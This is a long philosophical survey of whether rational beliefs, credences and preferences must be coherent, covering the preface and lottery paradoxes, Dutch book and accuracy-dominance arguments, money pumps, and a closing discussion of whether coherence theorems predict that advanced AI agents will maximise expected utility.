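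Kolodny could accept nearly all of this. The L helps because the crossing answer is probably right, whereas Ali's belief that he is Superman wouldn't help in this way. So the crossword shows that fitting with *well-supported* beliefs can count as evidence, but not that there is a reason to be coherent as such.

More recently, Risberg and Fogal (2025), in *Coherence and Incoherence*, have objected to the assumption, shared by the wide-scope and guarantee views, that attitudes cohere whenever they do not clash. A woman may believe that lichen is not a moss, that the museum opens at nine and that hydrogen has one electron. These beliefs do not conflict, but they hardly fit together either. Risberg and Fogal instead propose a view centred on support. If they are right, consistency is a small part of coherence, and a person could avoid every forbidden combination of beliefs even though her beliefs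 did nothing to support one another.

### Habits, and the uses of incoherence

Maria Lasonen-Aarnio rejects general requirements of coherence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her view, incoherence is irrational when it shows dispositions that conflict with being competent at following one's reasons. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend may happen to meet nobody, but his habit would cause a crash on another day. Similarly, someone who knowingly keeps two contradictory beliefs is probably not letting evidence guide her, and this will lead her into error elsewhere. A defender of this view could say the same of the credences that sum to 1.01, because a person who sets each number without regard to the other will often arrive at numbers that her evidence doesn't permit.

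Lasonen-Aarnio recommends habits of following evidence, which usually produce consistency as a by-product, so Kolodny's doubts about a habit of being coherent do not apply to them. Her view also allows exceptions. Someone with excellent habits might still become incoherent because she has misleading evidence about her evidence, or because she cannot tell exactly what she believes. The drawback is that the same pair of beliefs could be irrational in one person but not in another, depending on how each formed them. Ravi's critics condemned his beliefs about taxes without asking how he had formed them. Lasonen-Aarnio can reply that they could safely guess he had been careless, since almost any way of reaching such an obvious contradiction involves some carelessness.

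Field argues in *Embracing Incoherence* that incoherence can be good for a reasoner. She imagines Billy, who stays up all night reading conspiracy forums and acquires a large web of false beliefs that fit together. In the morning he reads a BBC report that conflicts with them and dismisses it as misleading. Sanjay reads the same things but believes the report, notices the conflict and is puzzled. Sanjay is better off, even though only Billy's beliefs are consistent, because the conflict gives Sanjay a reason to investigate. If he then reads other trustworthy sources, they may gradually outweigh the forums.

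The example is a strong objection to the idea that consistency is always an improvement, but it does less to show that inconsistency is itself good. Sanjay benefits because he treats the conflict as a sign of error, and he could hardly do so if he thought inconsistent beliefs were as good as consistent ones. He could also have suspended judgement and gone on reading. Remembering that his sources disagreed would have given him the same reason to inquire, without any contradictory beliefs. Field's best reply is that fallible people often don't know how many of their beliefs to suspend, and that giving up many connected beliefs at once is harder than tolerating a conflict for a while.

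Field also argues that rationality sometimes *requires* incoherence, though of another kind. Suppose rationality in fact forbids believing contradictions, and a student takes a logic course from a dialetheist who gives her good evidence that she ought to believe one. Field thinks the student should conclude that she ought to believe the contradiction, because her evidence supports that conclusion. But even a reasonable mistake about what rationality requires does not change what it requires, so she should not believe the contradiction. She then fails to believe something she thinks she ought to believe. Worsnip would say that her attitudes may fit her evidence but are still structurally irrational.

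However, the student's beliefs are consistent. She believes that she ought to believe the contradiction, but she doesn't believe the contradiction itself. Field claims only that inconsistent beliefs are sometimes permissible when incomplete or flawed evidence supports them. Kiesewetter would answer that when evidence supports p and not-p equally well, it supports believing neither.

### Consistency among other people

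In these arguments the person usually deliberates alone. Symons starts from her dealings with others and treats consistency as a virtue, mainly a disposition to correct oneself. On his account, a consistent person shapes her conduct to resemble the formal principle somewhat, and corrects herself when it doesn't. She need not know every logical truth, which would take superhuman powers.

His claim that people need this disposition to take part in social life partly answers Kolodny's question about habits. If Luke tells a friend in the morning that Quincy Street is safe and in the afternoon that it isn't, without noticing the contradiction, she will soon stop asking him for directions. He loses her trust even if half his answers are right. A habit of correcting himself would help him keep her trust, and it would benefit her too.

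This reason applies only where other people depend on what someone thinks, so a hermit has little need to make his opinions about distant galaxies consistent. It also doesn't require Luke to claim that he is never wrong. His friend may trust him more if he admits that some of his directions are probably mistaken, even though he believes each one when he gives it.

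## Can it be rational to hold beliefs that one knows cannot all be true?

Suppose Luke tells his friend that at least one of the directions he has given her this year is wrong, though he cannot say which. He still believes each of them, so he knows that his beliefs cannot all be true. Authors sometimes do this in print. *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson 1965) quotes a mathematics textbook whose author thanks his colleagues and then takes the blame for "the errors and shortcomings to be found herein". The author believed every statement in the book, or he would have taken it out. But he also believed that some of them were false, and an author who has received corrections to earlier books has good reason to expect errors in a new one.

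### Three hundred claims

Suppose a historian's new book makes 300 claims. Her evidence makes each one 99% likely, and an error in one does not make an error in another more or less likely. The probability that all the claims are true is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The probability of at least one error is about 95%, and on average a book like this contains three. She has good grounds for believing each claim and also for writing in the preface that at least one is false, but these 301 beliefs cannot all be true.

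The historian can consider all her beliefs at once and still see no reason to give up any particular one, whereas Carlos could keep his two beliefs about the driving test only by not putting them together. More research would help her only up to a point. If she made each claim 99.9% likely but wrote a ten-volume history with 3,000 claims, the probability that all were true would again be about 5%.

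She could make her beliefs consistent by dropping one. But if she drops claim 17, her remaining beliefs imply that it is false, although she thinks it is 99% likely to be true. If she drops the preface instead, her remaining beliefs imply that the book has no errors, which she thinks is 95% likely to be wrong.

Makinson tentatively answered that each of the author's beliefs is rational but the whole set is not. He admitted the "perhaps unwelcome" implication that the author must change his beliefs if he wants a rational set. *The preface paradox dissolved* (1987) describes an author who seems to have a duty to give up beliefs he has a right to keep. Makinson later became more sympathetic to the author. In *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (2012), he counts the possibility of rational but inconsistent beliefs among the lessons of such cases.

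### The lottery

The philosopher Henry Kyburg had published a similar puzzle in 1961. A fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, so each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing. If that is enough to justify belief, a person may believe of each ticket that it will lose, while also believing that one will win. Raising the required probability doesn't solve the puzzle, because for any threshold short of certainty, a large enough lottery gives each ticket a higher chance of losing.

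A natural remedy is to accept probable statements only if they do not introduce an inconsistency. According to *Probabilistic Acceptance* (2013), this makes what a person may believe depend on the order in which she considers the statements. Someone who starts from ticket 1 will accept that tickets 1 to 999 will lose and must conclude that ticket 1,000 will win. If she had started from ticket 1,000 and worked down, she would have concluded that ticket 1 will win.

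Some philosophers think the lottery and the preface need different treatment. John Pollock thought that nobody should believe of any ticket that it will lose, because the equally good case for believing this of the other tickets undermines the case for each one. But if the same principle applied to the historian, she could not believe anything in her own book. *Limitations of Skeptical Default Reasoning* (2013) sets out Pollock's reason for separating the two cases. Each ticket that loses makes the others slightly more likely to win, whereas the historian's 300 claims don't count against one another and could all be true. In *Justification and Defeat*, Pollock built the distinction into OSCAR, his program for automated reasoning.

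This difference is less important than it looks. *Probabilistic Acceptance* cites work by Goodwin and Neufeld on state and provincial lotteries, many of which have independent tickets. Nobody has to win such a lottery, but if enough people play, somebody almost certainly will. Each ticket is very likely to lose regardless of whether the others win, just as each of the historian's claims is very likely to be true.

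Richard Foley pointed out another difference, which holds up better. The historian may well *know* most of the things in her book, but nobody knows before the draw that a particular ticket will lose. Foley thought this difference mattered for knowledge but not for rational belief. He held the Lockean thesis, that believing a statement is rational when one's credence in it is above some threshold. On that view, inconsistent beliefs can be rational in both cases.

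### What a belief is worth

Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson argued in 2014 that it can be rational to hold beliefs that one knows cannot all be true, judging such beliefs by how well they serve the aim of believing what is true. In *Dr. Truthlove* (2015), Easwaran developed the argument using an imagined author who loves believing truths, hates believing falsehoods and cares about nothing else.

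Suppose a true belief scores +1, a false one −4, and having no opinion 0. If a statement has probability x, the expected score for believing it is x − 4(1 − x), or 5x − 4, which is positive when x is above 0.8. Each of the historian's claims has a probability of 0.99, and the statement in her preface has a probability of about 0.951, so the expected score is 0.95 for believing each claim and about 0.75 for believing the preface. The expected score for holding all these beliefs is the sum of these amounts.

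| What she believes | Consistent? | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| All 300 claims and the preface | no | 285.75 |
| All 300 claims, without the preface | yes | 285.00 |
| 299 claims and the preface | yes | 284.80 |
| None of the 301 | yes | 0 |

If the historian drops any one belief, the rest become consistent, but her expected total falls. In the cases of Avron's database and Johnston's welder, inconsistency was tolerated because removing it would have taken time and effort. The historian would be worse off dropping a belief even if doing so took no effort. She would gain only by finding out *which* claims are false, and she can't learn that from the inconsistency.

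Easwaran replaces consistency with a weaker condition, which he calls coherence. A set of beliefs is coherent if no alternative set on the same questions would score at least as well in every possible situation and better in at least one. (Other philosophers have used a similar test to argue that credences should obey probability theory.) The historian's beliefs are coherent because she believes exactly those of the 301 statements whose probability is above 0.8, which gives her set the highest expected score available. A set that did at least as well in every situation, and better in some situation with a chance of occurring, would have a higher expected score, which is impossible.

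A lottery with six tickets shows how an inconsistent set of beliefs can even be a safe choice. Someone who believes of each ticket that it will lose, and also that one will win, is certain to have six true beliefs and one false one, for a score of 2. If she believed only that one ticket will win, she would be certain to score 1.

The condition still rules out many inconsistent sets of beliefs. Believing both p and not-p always scores 1 − 4 = −3, so having no opinion, which scores 0, is better in every situation. The cook's three beliefs about her cooking could score at most 1 + 1 − 4 = −2, so she would also do better with no opinion on any of them. With this scoring, four beliefs that cannot all be true always score below 0, and five score at most 0. An inconsistent set can therefore meet Easwaran's condition only if every group of four or fewer beliefs within it is consistent.

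The penalty of 4 is arbitrary, but choosing another would not make consistency a general rule. If the penalty for a false belief were 100, the threshold would rise to just over 0.99, and the historian should believe none of her claims. She would then be consistent because she believed almost nothing about her subject. Easwaran follows William James in letting individuals decide how to weigh gaining truths against avoiding errors. However, at any threshold below 1, a longer and better-researched book could raise the same problem.

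A defender of consistency can object that adding up the scores of separate beliefs assumes that nothing else about the set matters. Easwaran acknowledges that this is a substantive assumption. Someone who valued consistency for its own sake could add a bonus for it. But a bonus of less than 0.75 points would not change the historian's choice, and a larger one would require her to give up a belief that is probably true to gain consistency, which makes none of her other beliefs more accurate. It is hard to see why anyone who wants to know about history should do that.

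### More than high probability

According to the scoring argument, any statement that is probable enough is worth believing, but many philosophers think belief requires more than high probability. Littlejohn (2024) agrees with them in *Are there counterexamples to the consistency principle?*, but argues that it can still be rational to hold beliefs one knows to be inconsistent.

Littlejohn begins with the kind of belief that makes emotions such as blame and grief appropriate. Suppose Uncle Vic was one of 1,000 prisoners in a yard when all but one attacked a guard. It is 99.9% likely that Vic took part, but it seems wrong to blame him on that basis. If Aunt Agnes writes that she saw him do it, blaming him becomes reasonable, even if her letters are less than 99.9% reliable. Littlejohn concludes that testimony can justify this kind of belief, but purely statistical evidence cannot, however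 high the probability. He argues that a rational belief must be likely enough to be knowledge, and nobody could know from the numbers alone that Vic was involved. For the same reason, a person should not believe, in this sense, that her lottery ticket will lose.

Suppose someone receives 100 letters from trusted relatives, each reporting a different death in the family. She is 95% confident in each letter, so she expects about five to be mistaken. It still seems rational to believe each one and to grieve. If it weren't, people could never rationally believe large amounts of ordinary testimony. Then a reliable source tells her that exactly one of the letters is mistaken. Her confidence in each should rise to 99%. Anyone who insists on consistency must say that she could rationally believe all the letters when she expected five mistakes, but must stop when she learns there is only one. Littlejohn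 finds this implausible, because the news has made each of her beliefs more likely to be true.

Martin Smith's account of belief leads to the opposite conclusion. On his view, evidence justifies a belief only if we would need a special explanation for the belief being false. If Agnes's letter were false, we would want to know whether she had lied or been confused, whereas a winning lottery ticket needs no explanation beyond chance. Smith's account handles the lottery well, and it makes rational beliefs consistent, since everything supported in this way is true together in the most normal situations. But when the reliable source reports a mistake, one letter must be false even in the most normal situations, and it could be any of them. The account then seems to require giving up belief in every one of the 100 letters.

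Smith supports his position with a legal example in which 100 people carry televisions out of a shop during a riot, and the till shows that only one of them paid. He argues that convicting all 100 would amount to deliberately convicting an innocent person, even though we do not know which one. Littlejohn replies that it matters whether we know that a particular person is innocent or only that someone in the group is. He compares this with a moral view on which we weigh individuals' complaints one at a time rather than adding them up. Applied to beliefs, this would mean considering the 1% risk that each letter is wrong, without treating the whole pile as a further thing to get right.

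That comparison will persuade only people who are willing to assess beliefs separately, which is much of what is in dispute. Littlejohn's simpler reply to the looting example is that the evidence against each person is purely statistical and would not justify convicting even one of them. Courts that have good evidence in every case can be sure that they have convicted somebody innocent over the years, but few people think they should therefore release everyone they convicted.

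### Saying only that errors are likely

The historian could avoid the problem by writing a more careful preface. If she believes her 300 claims and believes only that the book *probably* contains an error, her beliefs are consistent, because probable things sometimes fail to happen. Jacquette's *Logic of the Preface Paradox* restates both sides as probabilities: it is highly probable that what the book says is true, and also highly probable that the book contains some errors. If the first statement concerns each claim taken separately, the two statements do not conflict.

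This is good advice for some authors. Littlejohn himself doubts that statistics alone would justify an outright belief that one of the letters is mistaken, and the historian's evidence for her preface is partly statistical. But the advice does not always work. Suppose a fact-checker says she has found exactly one false claim in the book but has lost her notes and can't say which claim it is. The historian now has testimony that there is an error, so it would be unreasonable for her to say that an error is merely likely. Yet each of her claims is now 299/300 likely to be true, or about 99.7%, which is higher than before.

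She could apply the advice to the claims as well, and believe only that each is probably true. But then she would have to do the same for nearly everything she reads, remembers or hears from others, and she would be consistent because she had replaced most of her beliefs with estimates of probability.

David Christensen argues that it would be strange for an author to have no opinion about whether his own book contains errors. In *Putting logic in its place* (2004), he imagines a historian who admits that two of his rivals check details more carefully than he does. The historian is sure that their new books contain errors, as every earlier book in the field has, so it would be absurd for him to believe that his own has none. Yet he believes each claim in his book, so he must believe this if he has to accept everything that follows from his beliefs. In a review of the book, also titled *Putting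 Logic in its Place*, Talbott (2005) recounts what happens when a learned society offers a large prize for any history in which nobody finds an error within a year. Under the same requirement, the historian would have to expect to win the money, and to turn down a good deal on a used car because he will soon be able to afford his dream car.

Strictly speaking, these results come from the demand to believe all the consequences of one's beliefs. Consistency alone would allow the historian to suspend judgement about whether his book contains an error. But this would also be odd, since he has no doubt that books by more careful people contain errors.

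### Why contradictions still refute

Anyone who defends the historian must explain, as Priest had to, how a contradiction can still be used to refute someone. Lawyers derive contradictions to discredit witnesses, and mathematicians derive them to disprove assumptions, but an author could apparently answer every such criticism by pointing to her preface.

Christensen answers that logic directly constrains credences but not all-or-nothing beliefs. A contradiction must have a credence of 0, and if p implies q, then q must have at least as high a credence as p. These rules explain why some inconsistencies are damaging and others are not. If several statements cannot all be true, at least one is false in every possible situation, so their probabilities of being false must add up to at least 1.

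This means that at least one of the cook's three beliefs has at least a 1/3 chance of being false. She cannot reasonably be 99% confident in all three, so the contradiction gives her a reason to reconsider them. For the historian's 301 beliefs, the same rule requires only that at least one has at least a 1/301 chance of being false. Each of her claims already has a 1% chance of being false, which is more than 1/301, so she has nothing to revise.

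The rule also explains how people refute a claim by deriving a contradiction from it. If a claim conflicts with two premises that are each 99% likely, the claim can be at most 2% likely, which is a good reason to reject it. If deriving the contradiction takes 300 such premises, their chances of being false add up to 3, and the rule puts no limit on the claim's probability. Mathematicians can use long proofs by contradiction because their axioms are nearly certain, so the total stays small. A witness cannot use the preface paradox to excuse contradictions in her testimony, because her cross-examiner usually needs only two or three of her statements to derive one.

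Talbott thinks Christensen has moved the traditional requirement from beliefs to credences more than he has rejected it. The new rules are as demanding as the old ones and raise a similar problem. Talbott imagines a psychologist who accepts the evidence that people's credences often break the laws of probability, even when they have studied statistics, but insists that his own are perfectly coherent. He would be as arrogant as an author who claimed his book had no errors. This is a fair criticism of perfect coherence as a standard for human beings. It does not weaken the explanation of why short contradictions matter more than long ones, because that explanation relies on only one simple fact about probability.

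### Joining beliefs together

The historian's 301 beliefs lead to an explicit contradiction only if we add the rule that anyone who believes p and believes q should also believe "p and q". If she applied this rule 300 times, she would arrive at the single belief that all her claims are true and at least one of them is not. That belief would be false in every possible situation, so it would be certain to score −4.

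The argument for her 301 beliefs does not support this last one, because joining claims with "and" makes the result less probable. If each claim is 99% likely, two together are about 98% likely, and with 23 the probability falls below 80%. The rule is therefore safe only for a few well-supported beliefs at a time. Makinson proposed keeping it as a "lossy" rule, and the falling probabilities show what is lost with each use. It is also the only rule of deduction that can fail for someone who believes whatever is probable enough. *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025) shows that if such a person believes the conjunction of every two of their beliefs, they also believe everything else that follows from their beliefs.

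People constantly combine their beliefs, for example when they plan a journey from a train timetable, a map and a museum's opening hours. The historian can still do this if she gives up the rule, but she has to keep some track of how much uncertainty she has combined. Defenders of consistency think the point of having beliefs, rather than credences, is to avoid having to track this. That is a reason to want beliefs that combine safely, as they usually do within a short plan, but it isn't evidence that a book of 300 claims is free of errors.

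The historian also differs from Priest, who believes that a particular statement is both true and false. She thinks each of her claims is either true or false, not both, and that at least one is false. She would also pass Yudkowsky's test, since she never believes both p and not-p. When a reader shows her that claim 212 is wrong, she deletes it from the next edition, but she still has good reason to leave the preface as it is.

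## Do degrees of belief and preferences have to cohere?

Christensen allowed the historian to hold inconsistent beliefs, but he still required her credences to obey the laws of probability, including the rule that credences in p and not-p sum to 1. Suppose Nora reads the forecast in the morning and becomes 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow. In the afternoon she sees a clear sky and becomes 60% confident that tomorrow will be dry, without revising her opinion about rain. Her two credences now sum to 1.2, which violates the rule.

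A credence of 0.6 is neither true nor false, so the fault in Nora's two credences can't be that one of them must be false. Philosophers have instead looked for the fault in the bets she ought to think fair and in how far her credences are from the truth.

### A sure loss

A bookmaker sells two tickets. One pays a dollar if it rains tomorrow and the other pays a dollar if it doesn't. Nora is 60% confident that it will rain and also 60% confident that it won't, so 60 cents seems to her a fair price for each ticket. If she buys both, she pays $1.20 and gets back exactly one dollar, so she loses 20 cents whatever the weather. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. If she were only 20% confident of each outcome, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from her for 40 cents, and she would owe a dollar. If she were 60% confident of rain and 40% confident of no rain, she would break even.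 In general, a bookmaker who trades at the prices a person thinks fair can guarantee her a loss only if her degrees of belief break the laws of probability.

The argument comes from Frank Ramsey's essay "Truth and Probability". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, he mentioned the bookmaker only in passing, and philosophers have argued ever since about what he meant to show. The argument is weak as a warning about money, because no bookmaker knows Nora's credences or can make her bet. Even if she did lose the 20 cents, this would show that her opinions cost her money, but not that they were bad opinions about the weather.

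Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined credences through betting preferences, so that being 60% confident of rain just means valuing the first ticket at 60 cents. On this definition, Nora's fault is that she values the same pair of tickets at $1.20 when she considers them one at a time and at $1 when she notices that together they are worth exactly $1.

Christensen rejects this definition in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* (1996). He grants that a credence may be defined partly by its effects, but these include effects on other credences as well as on bets. Everyone in the debate assumes that Nora can be 60% confident of rain without being 40% confident that it will be dry. If her confidence in rain can fail to have its proper effect on another credence, it can also fail to have its proper effect on her bets. He adds that a creature with opinions but no preferences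 would still be at fault if it thought rain more likely than "rain or snow".

His own version keeps the bets but does not depend on anyone placing them.

1. A credence of 0.6 in rain sanctions 60 cents as a fair price for the ticket. Other things being equal, Nora should judge the price fair, though she may have good reasons not to bet.
2. If someone who knows nothing about the weather can work out how to use a set of prices to inflict a certain loss, something is wrong with the prices.
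3. If one person's credences sanction every price in a faulty set, something is wrong with the credences.

On this reading, the sure loss is a sign that Nora's credences are defective, not a prediction that she will lose money. Anyone can find the defect without looking at the sky, so it must lie in how her credences fit together, like the fault in the cook's three beliefs.

A critic could say that the first step is circular, because the rule connecting credences with fair prices comes from a decision theory that already requires coherent credences. Christensen answers that someone can see why 60% confidence makes 60 cents fair without knowing any laws of probability. The third step is easier to doubt. It treats prices that are fair separately as fair together, and someone who doesn't see why Nora's credences should add up may not see why her prices should. But with one-dollar tickets, it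 is hard to explain why owning the first should change the fair price of the second. Christensen offers the argument as intuitive support for the laws of probability, not as a proof.

### Further from the truth than necessary

In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce defended coherent credences without mentioning bets. His argument needs a measure of inaccuracy, and the usual choice is the Brier penalty. It squares the difference between each credence and the statement's truth value, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, and then adds the squares. Nora has credence 0.6 that it will rain and 0.6 that it will not. If it rains, her penalty is (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. If it stays dry, the two terms swap and the total is the same.

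| Credence in rain, in no rain | Coherent? | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it is dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6 | no | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | yes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | yes | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.1, 0.9 | yes | 1.62 | 0.02 |

Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 have a lower penalty than Nora's in both kinds of weather, so philosophers say that these credences accuracy-dominate hers. Joyce and others have proved that, for many ways of calculating the penalty, every incoherent set of credences is dominated by some coherent set, and no coherent set is dominated.

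The result depends on the penalty. If we add up the plain distances without squaring them, Nora scores 1 in either kind of weather, and no other pair of credences does better in both. Joyce's defenders reject plain distance because it rewards exaggeration. A person with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain would expect a penalty of 0.96 for keeping them and only 0.8 for becoming certain of rain. With squared distances, she expects to do best by keeping the credences she has. This is a good reason to prefer squaring, but it selects a penalty under which people with coherent credences never expect to gain by changing them, and someone who doubts that coherence matters could ask why the penalty should meet that condition.

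Joyce took the theorem to show that people ought to have coherent credences. Daoust (2020), in *Consistency, Obligations, and Accuracy-Dominance Vindications*, argues that it supports only the weaker conclusion that they ought not to have incoherent ones. These conclusions differ, even though any pair of credences about rain is either coherent or incoherent, because the argument finds a fault in each incoherent pair without showing that each coherent pair is good. For example, if it rains, the coherent pair of 0.1 for rain and 0.9 for no rain has a penalty of 1.62, about three times Nora's. Similarly, learning that one restaurant is both dirtier and more expensive than the place next door gives a diner a reason to avoid it, but no reason to eat at whichever other restaurant she happens to pass.

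Daoust thinks the stronger conclusion follows from the weaker one only with a disputed assumption about how reasons against one thing become reasons for another. Separating the two conclusions lets both sides keep the most plausible part of their views. Kolodny can still say that coherence does not make anyone's opinions true, and Joyce can still say that incoherence has a fault that matters to someone who cares only about truth.

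The theorem also doesn't imply that Nora should move to 0.5 and 0.5. Suppose she learns that the chance of rain is 60%. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 then have an expected penalty of 0.6 × 0.32 + 0.4 × 0.72 = 0.48, which is lower than the guaranteed 0.50 for 0.5 and 0.5. They do not dominate her present credences, because they would do worse on a dry day, but her evidence favours them. Joyce agrees that dominance is not a recommendation of the dominating credences. In a passage that Konek quotes in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, Joyce compares it to telling someone that the weather in Churchill, Manitoba, is better than the weather in Vostok, Antarctica, in every season.

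### Less incoherent, and better?

Nobody's credences are coherent on every subject, if only because making them so would take too much calculation. The arguments so far would not help us much if a small incoherence were as bad as a large one. We therefore need a way to measure incoherence and a reason to reduce it.

One measure is the distance from a person's credences to the nearest coherent ones. For Nora, the nearest coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5. Each of her credences is 0.1 away, so the sum of the squared distances is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. Her penalty of 0.52 exceeds 0.50 by the same amount, because for a large family of penalties, this kind of measure equals the greatest improvement in accuracy that a person could guarantee by changing her credences.

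Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel's *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (2017) uses measures of this kind to show that certain ways of becoming less incoherent always improve accuracy. One is to move straight towards the nearest coherent credences. Nora gains even if she goes only halfway, to 0.55 and 0.55, because her penalty falls to 0.505 whatever the weather and the bookmaker's guaranteed profit falls from 20 cents to 10.

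Reducing incoherence in some other way may do harm. Credences of 0.1 in rain and 0.88 in no rain sum to 0.98, so they are much closer to coherence than Nora's, but their penalty is about 1.58 if it rains.

Konek objects that how well someone's credences protect them from bookmakers is a poor measure of how useful those credences are, since a conspiracy theorist may be as well protected as an expert forecaster. His example is a biased coin, but Nora's party also illustrates the point. Suppose an outdoor party is worth 10 to her if it stays dry and 0 if it rains, while an indoor one is worth 4.5 either way. If the real chance of rain is 60%, the outdoor party is worth 4 on average, so she should hold it indoors.

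If she goes by her credence of 0.6 in rain, she will make the right choice and reject the outdoor party. If she goes by her credence of 0.6 in dry weather, she will value the outdoor party at 6 and choose it. If she changes both credences to 0.5, the bookmaker can no longer exploit her and her accuracy is guaranteed to improve, but she will value the outdoor party at 5 and choose it whichever credence she uses. Lowering only her credence in dry weather, from 0.6 to 0.4, would have led her to the right choice every time. Konek proposes measuring practical value by how well credences guide choices in general, rather than by betting losses. He shows that if this measure is similar enough to the measure of accuracy, some way of reducing incoherence is certain to improve both accuracy and practical value.

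In *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, Babic objects instead that comparisons of incoherence depend too much on luck. He imagines two people who each spread their confidence over every possible chance of tails, *t*, from 0 to 1, for a coin of unknown bias. Each person's confidence can be drawn as a curve, and coherence requires the area under it to be 1. The first person's curve is 1/(1 − *t*), which has an infinite area. The second person's is 1/√(*t*(1 − *t*)), which has an area of π, so she is closer to coherence.

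They toss the coin once, and each takes account of the result by multiplying the height of her curve at every point by the probability that a coin with that bias would land as it did. If the coin lands tails, the first area is still infinite and the second is about 1.57. If it lands heads, the first curve becomes flat with an area of exactly 1, so the first person is now perfectly coherent, while the second area is again about 1.57. Both people responded to the evidence in the same way, yet which of them counts as more rational depends on how the coin landed. Babic thinks a standard of rationality should not depend on luck like this.

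In the example, Babic deliberately skips the usual last step, dividing by the total area so that it becomes 1 again, because that would remove this kind of incoherence all at once and leave nothing to compare. Without that step, even someone who started with a flat, perfectly coherent curve would end up with an area of 1/2. He has found a real difficulty for anyone who wants to rank people by their incoherence as they learn. But it does not affect Nora's choice at a single moment, when she can still be certain of improving her accuracy by moving from 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.55 and 0.55.

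### The money pump

Preferences can also be incoherent. Suppose Nora prefers almond cake to banana cake, banana to carrot, and carrot to almond. She has a slice of almond cake, and a baker offers to exchange it for carrot cake for one cent. She prefers carrot, so she pays. He then offers her banana for the carrot, and finally almond for the banana, each for another cent. She accepts both offers and ends up with the slice she started with and three cents less. The baker can repeat these trades, which is why philosophers call this a money pump.

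The money pump works only if Nora will pay for every exchange she prefers, doesn't think ahead, and keeps dealing with someone who knows her preferences and wants her money. She must also keep those preferences after she notices what is happening.

She can avoid this version just by looking ahead. If she knows that the baker will make exactly these three offers, she can see that once she holds the banana cake, she will exchange it for almond. Accepting the second offer would therefore mean giving up carrot for almond, and she prefers carrot. So she pays one cent for the carrot cake, refuses the second offer and leaves with a cake she prefers to the one she brought. Philosophers have designed more elaborate pumps to exploit people who plan ahead, and Johan Gustafsson defends such arguments in his 2022 book.

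We can also read the money pump the way Christensen reads the Dutch book, as a sign that Nora's preferences conflict even if she never meets the baker. Katja Grace, who writes about the future of AI, has questioned whether an agent with conflicting preferences has any reason to see the conflict as a fault. Losing three cents looks bad from outside, but Nora considered each change that led to the loss an improvement. It isn't clear why she should reform her preferences because of the loss and ignore the improvements.

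Grace compares having incoherent preferences to believing a contradiction. Suppose someone is indifferent between an apple and one dollar, and also between an apple and two dollars. She will then exchange one dollar for an apple and the apple for two dollars, or do the reverse, without minding any step. If she values everything else in money, her preferences imply that all sorts of things are worth the same. Grace observes that this person could equally well call it an improvement to become more coherent or less coherent.

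This is the idea of parity again, applied to preferences, and Harman's reply to explosion works here too. People whose preferences imply that everything is equally good don't regard everything as equally good, as Grace herself notes. Nora's case also has a more direct answer. However she ranks the three cakes, almond cake and three cents will be better than almond cake alone, provided she still likes money. She can therefore see that the series of exchanges was a mistake before deciding which of her preferences to change. This reply would not persuade someone who did not want to settle on any order, and Grace was right to ask for an argument that does not assume one.

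### Preferences with gaps

Avoiding cycles is only part of what decision theorists usually require. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that we can describe someone as maximising expected utility exactly when her preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: given any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
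- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she still does when each is mixed with the same chance of some third option.
- Continuity: roughly, no outcome is infinitely better or worse than another.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), argues that a sensible agent could fail the first condition. Suppose Nora must choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, as she would be between two piles of ten dollars, adding a dollar to either option would make her prefer it. But it seems quite possible that she still wouldn't prefer the egg if a dollar were added to it. In that case she is not indifferent, and her preferences have a gap.

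Gaps in her preferences seem to allow another money pump. Suppose she has the egg and someone offers her the album for it. She has no preference against the exchange, so she might accept. Someone then offers her the egg back for the album and one dollar. She has no preference against this either, but accepting would leave her with the egg and a dollar less. Her preferences permit each exchange but, unlike in the cake example, don't push her to make it. Thornley points out that she can protect herself by never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up the egg, she will refuse to pay a dollar to get it back, so she keeps the album.

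He also argues that, if her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers and her own later choices, this policy never requires her to act against a preference. John Wentworth had suggested trading only for something one strictly prefers, which also stops the pump but can waste opportunities. If someone offered Nora the album for the egg, and then the egg plus a dollar for the album, under that rule she would refuse the first exchange and never get the extra dollar.

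Gustafsson would object that a rational choice depends only on what a person can still get, so an egg that Nora has already given up should not affect her choice. That principle is plausible for many decisions, but it is harder to accept here, because remembering what she gave up prevents a loss and has no downside for her. Incompleteness also doesn't make preferences inconsistent, just as having no opinion about a question doesn't make a person's beliefs inconsistent.

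### Must capable agents become coherent?

People also use money pumps to predict what advanced AI systems will be like. Thornley sets out the usual argument as follows.

1. According to certain theorems, an agent that cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy, one that is worse than some alternative in a way the agent cares about and better in none.
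2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So we will be able to represent them as maximising expected utility.

Thornley denies that any theorem shows that agents with incoherent preferences can be exploited. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects four conditions on preferences with expected utility, but it doesn't concern exploitation. Dutch book results do, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief. The complete class theorem comes closest, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive. Money pump arguments are meant to show that preferences must meet those two conditions, but they depend on assumptions about how agents choose that Thornley's policy shows to be doubtful.

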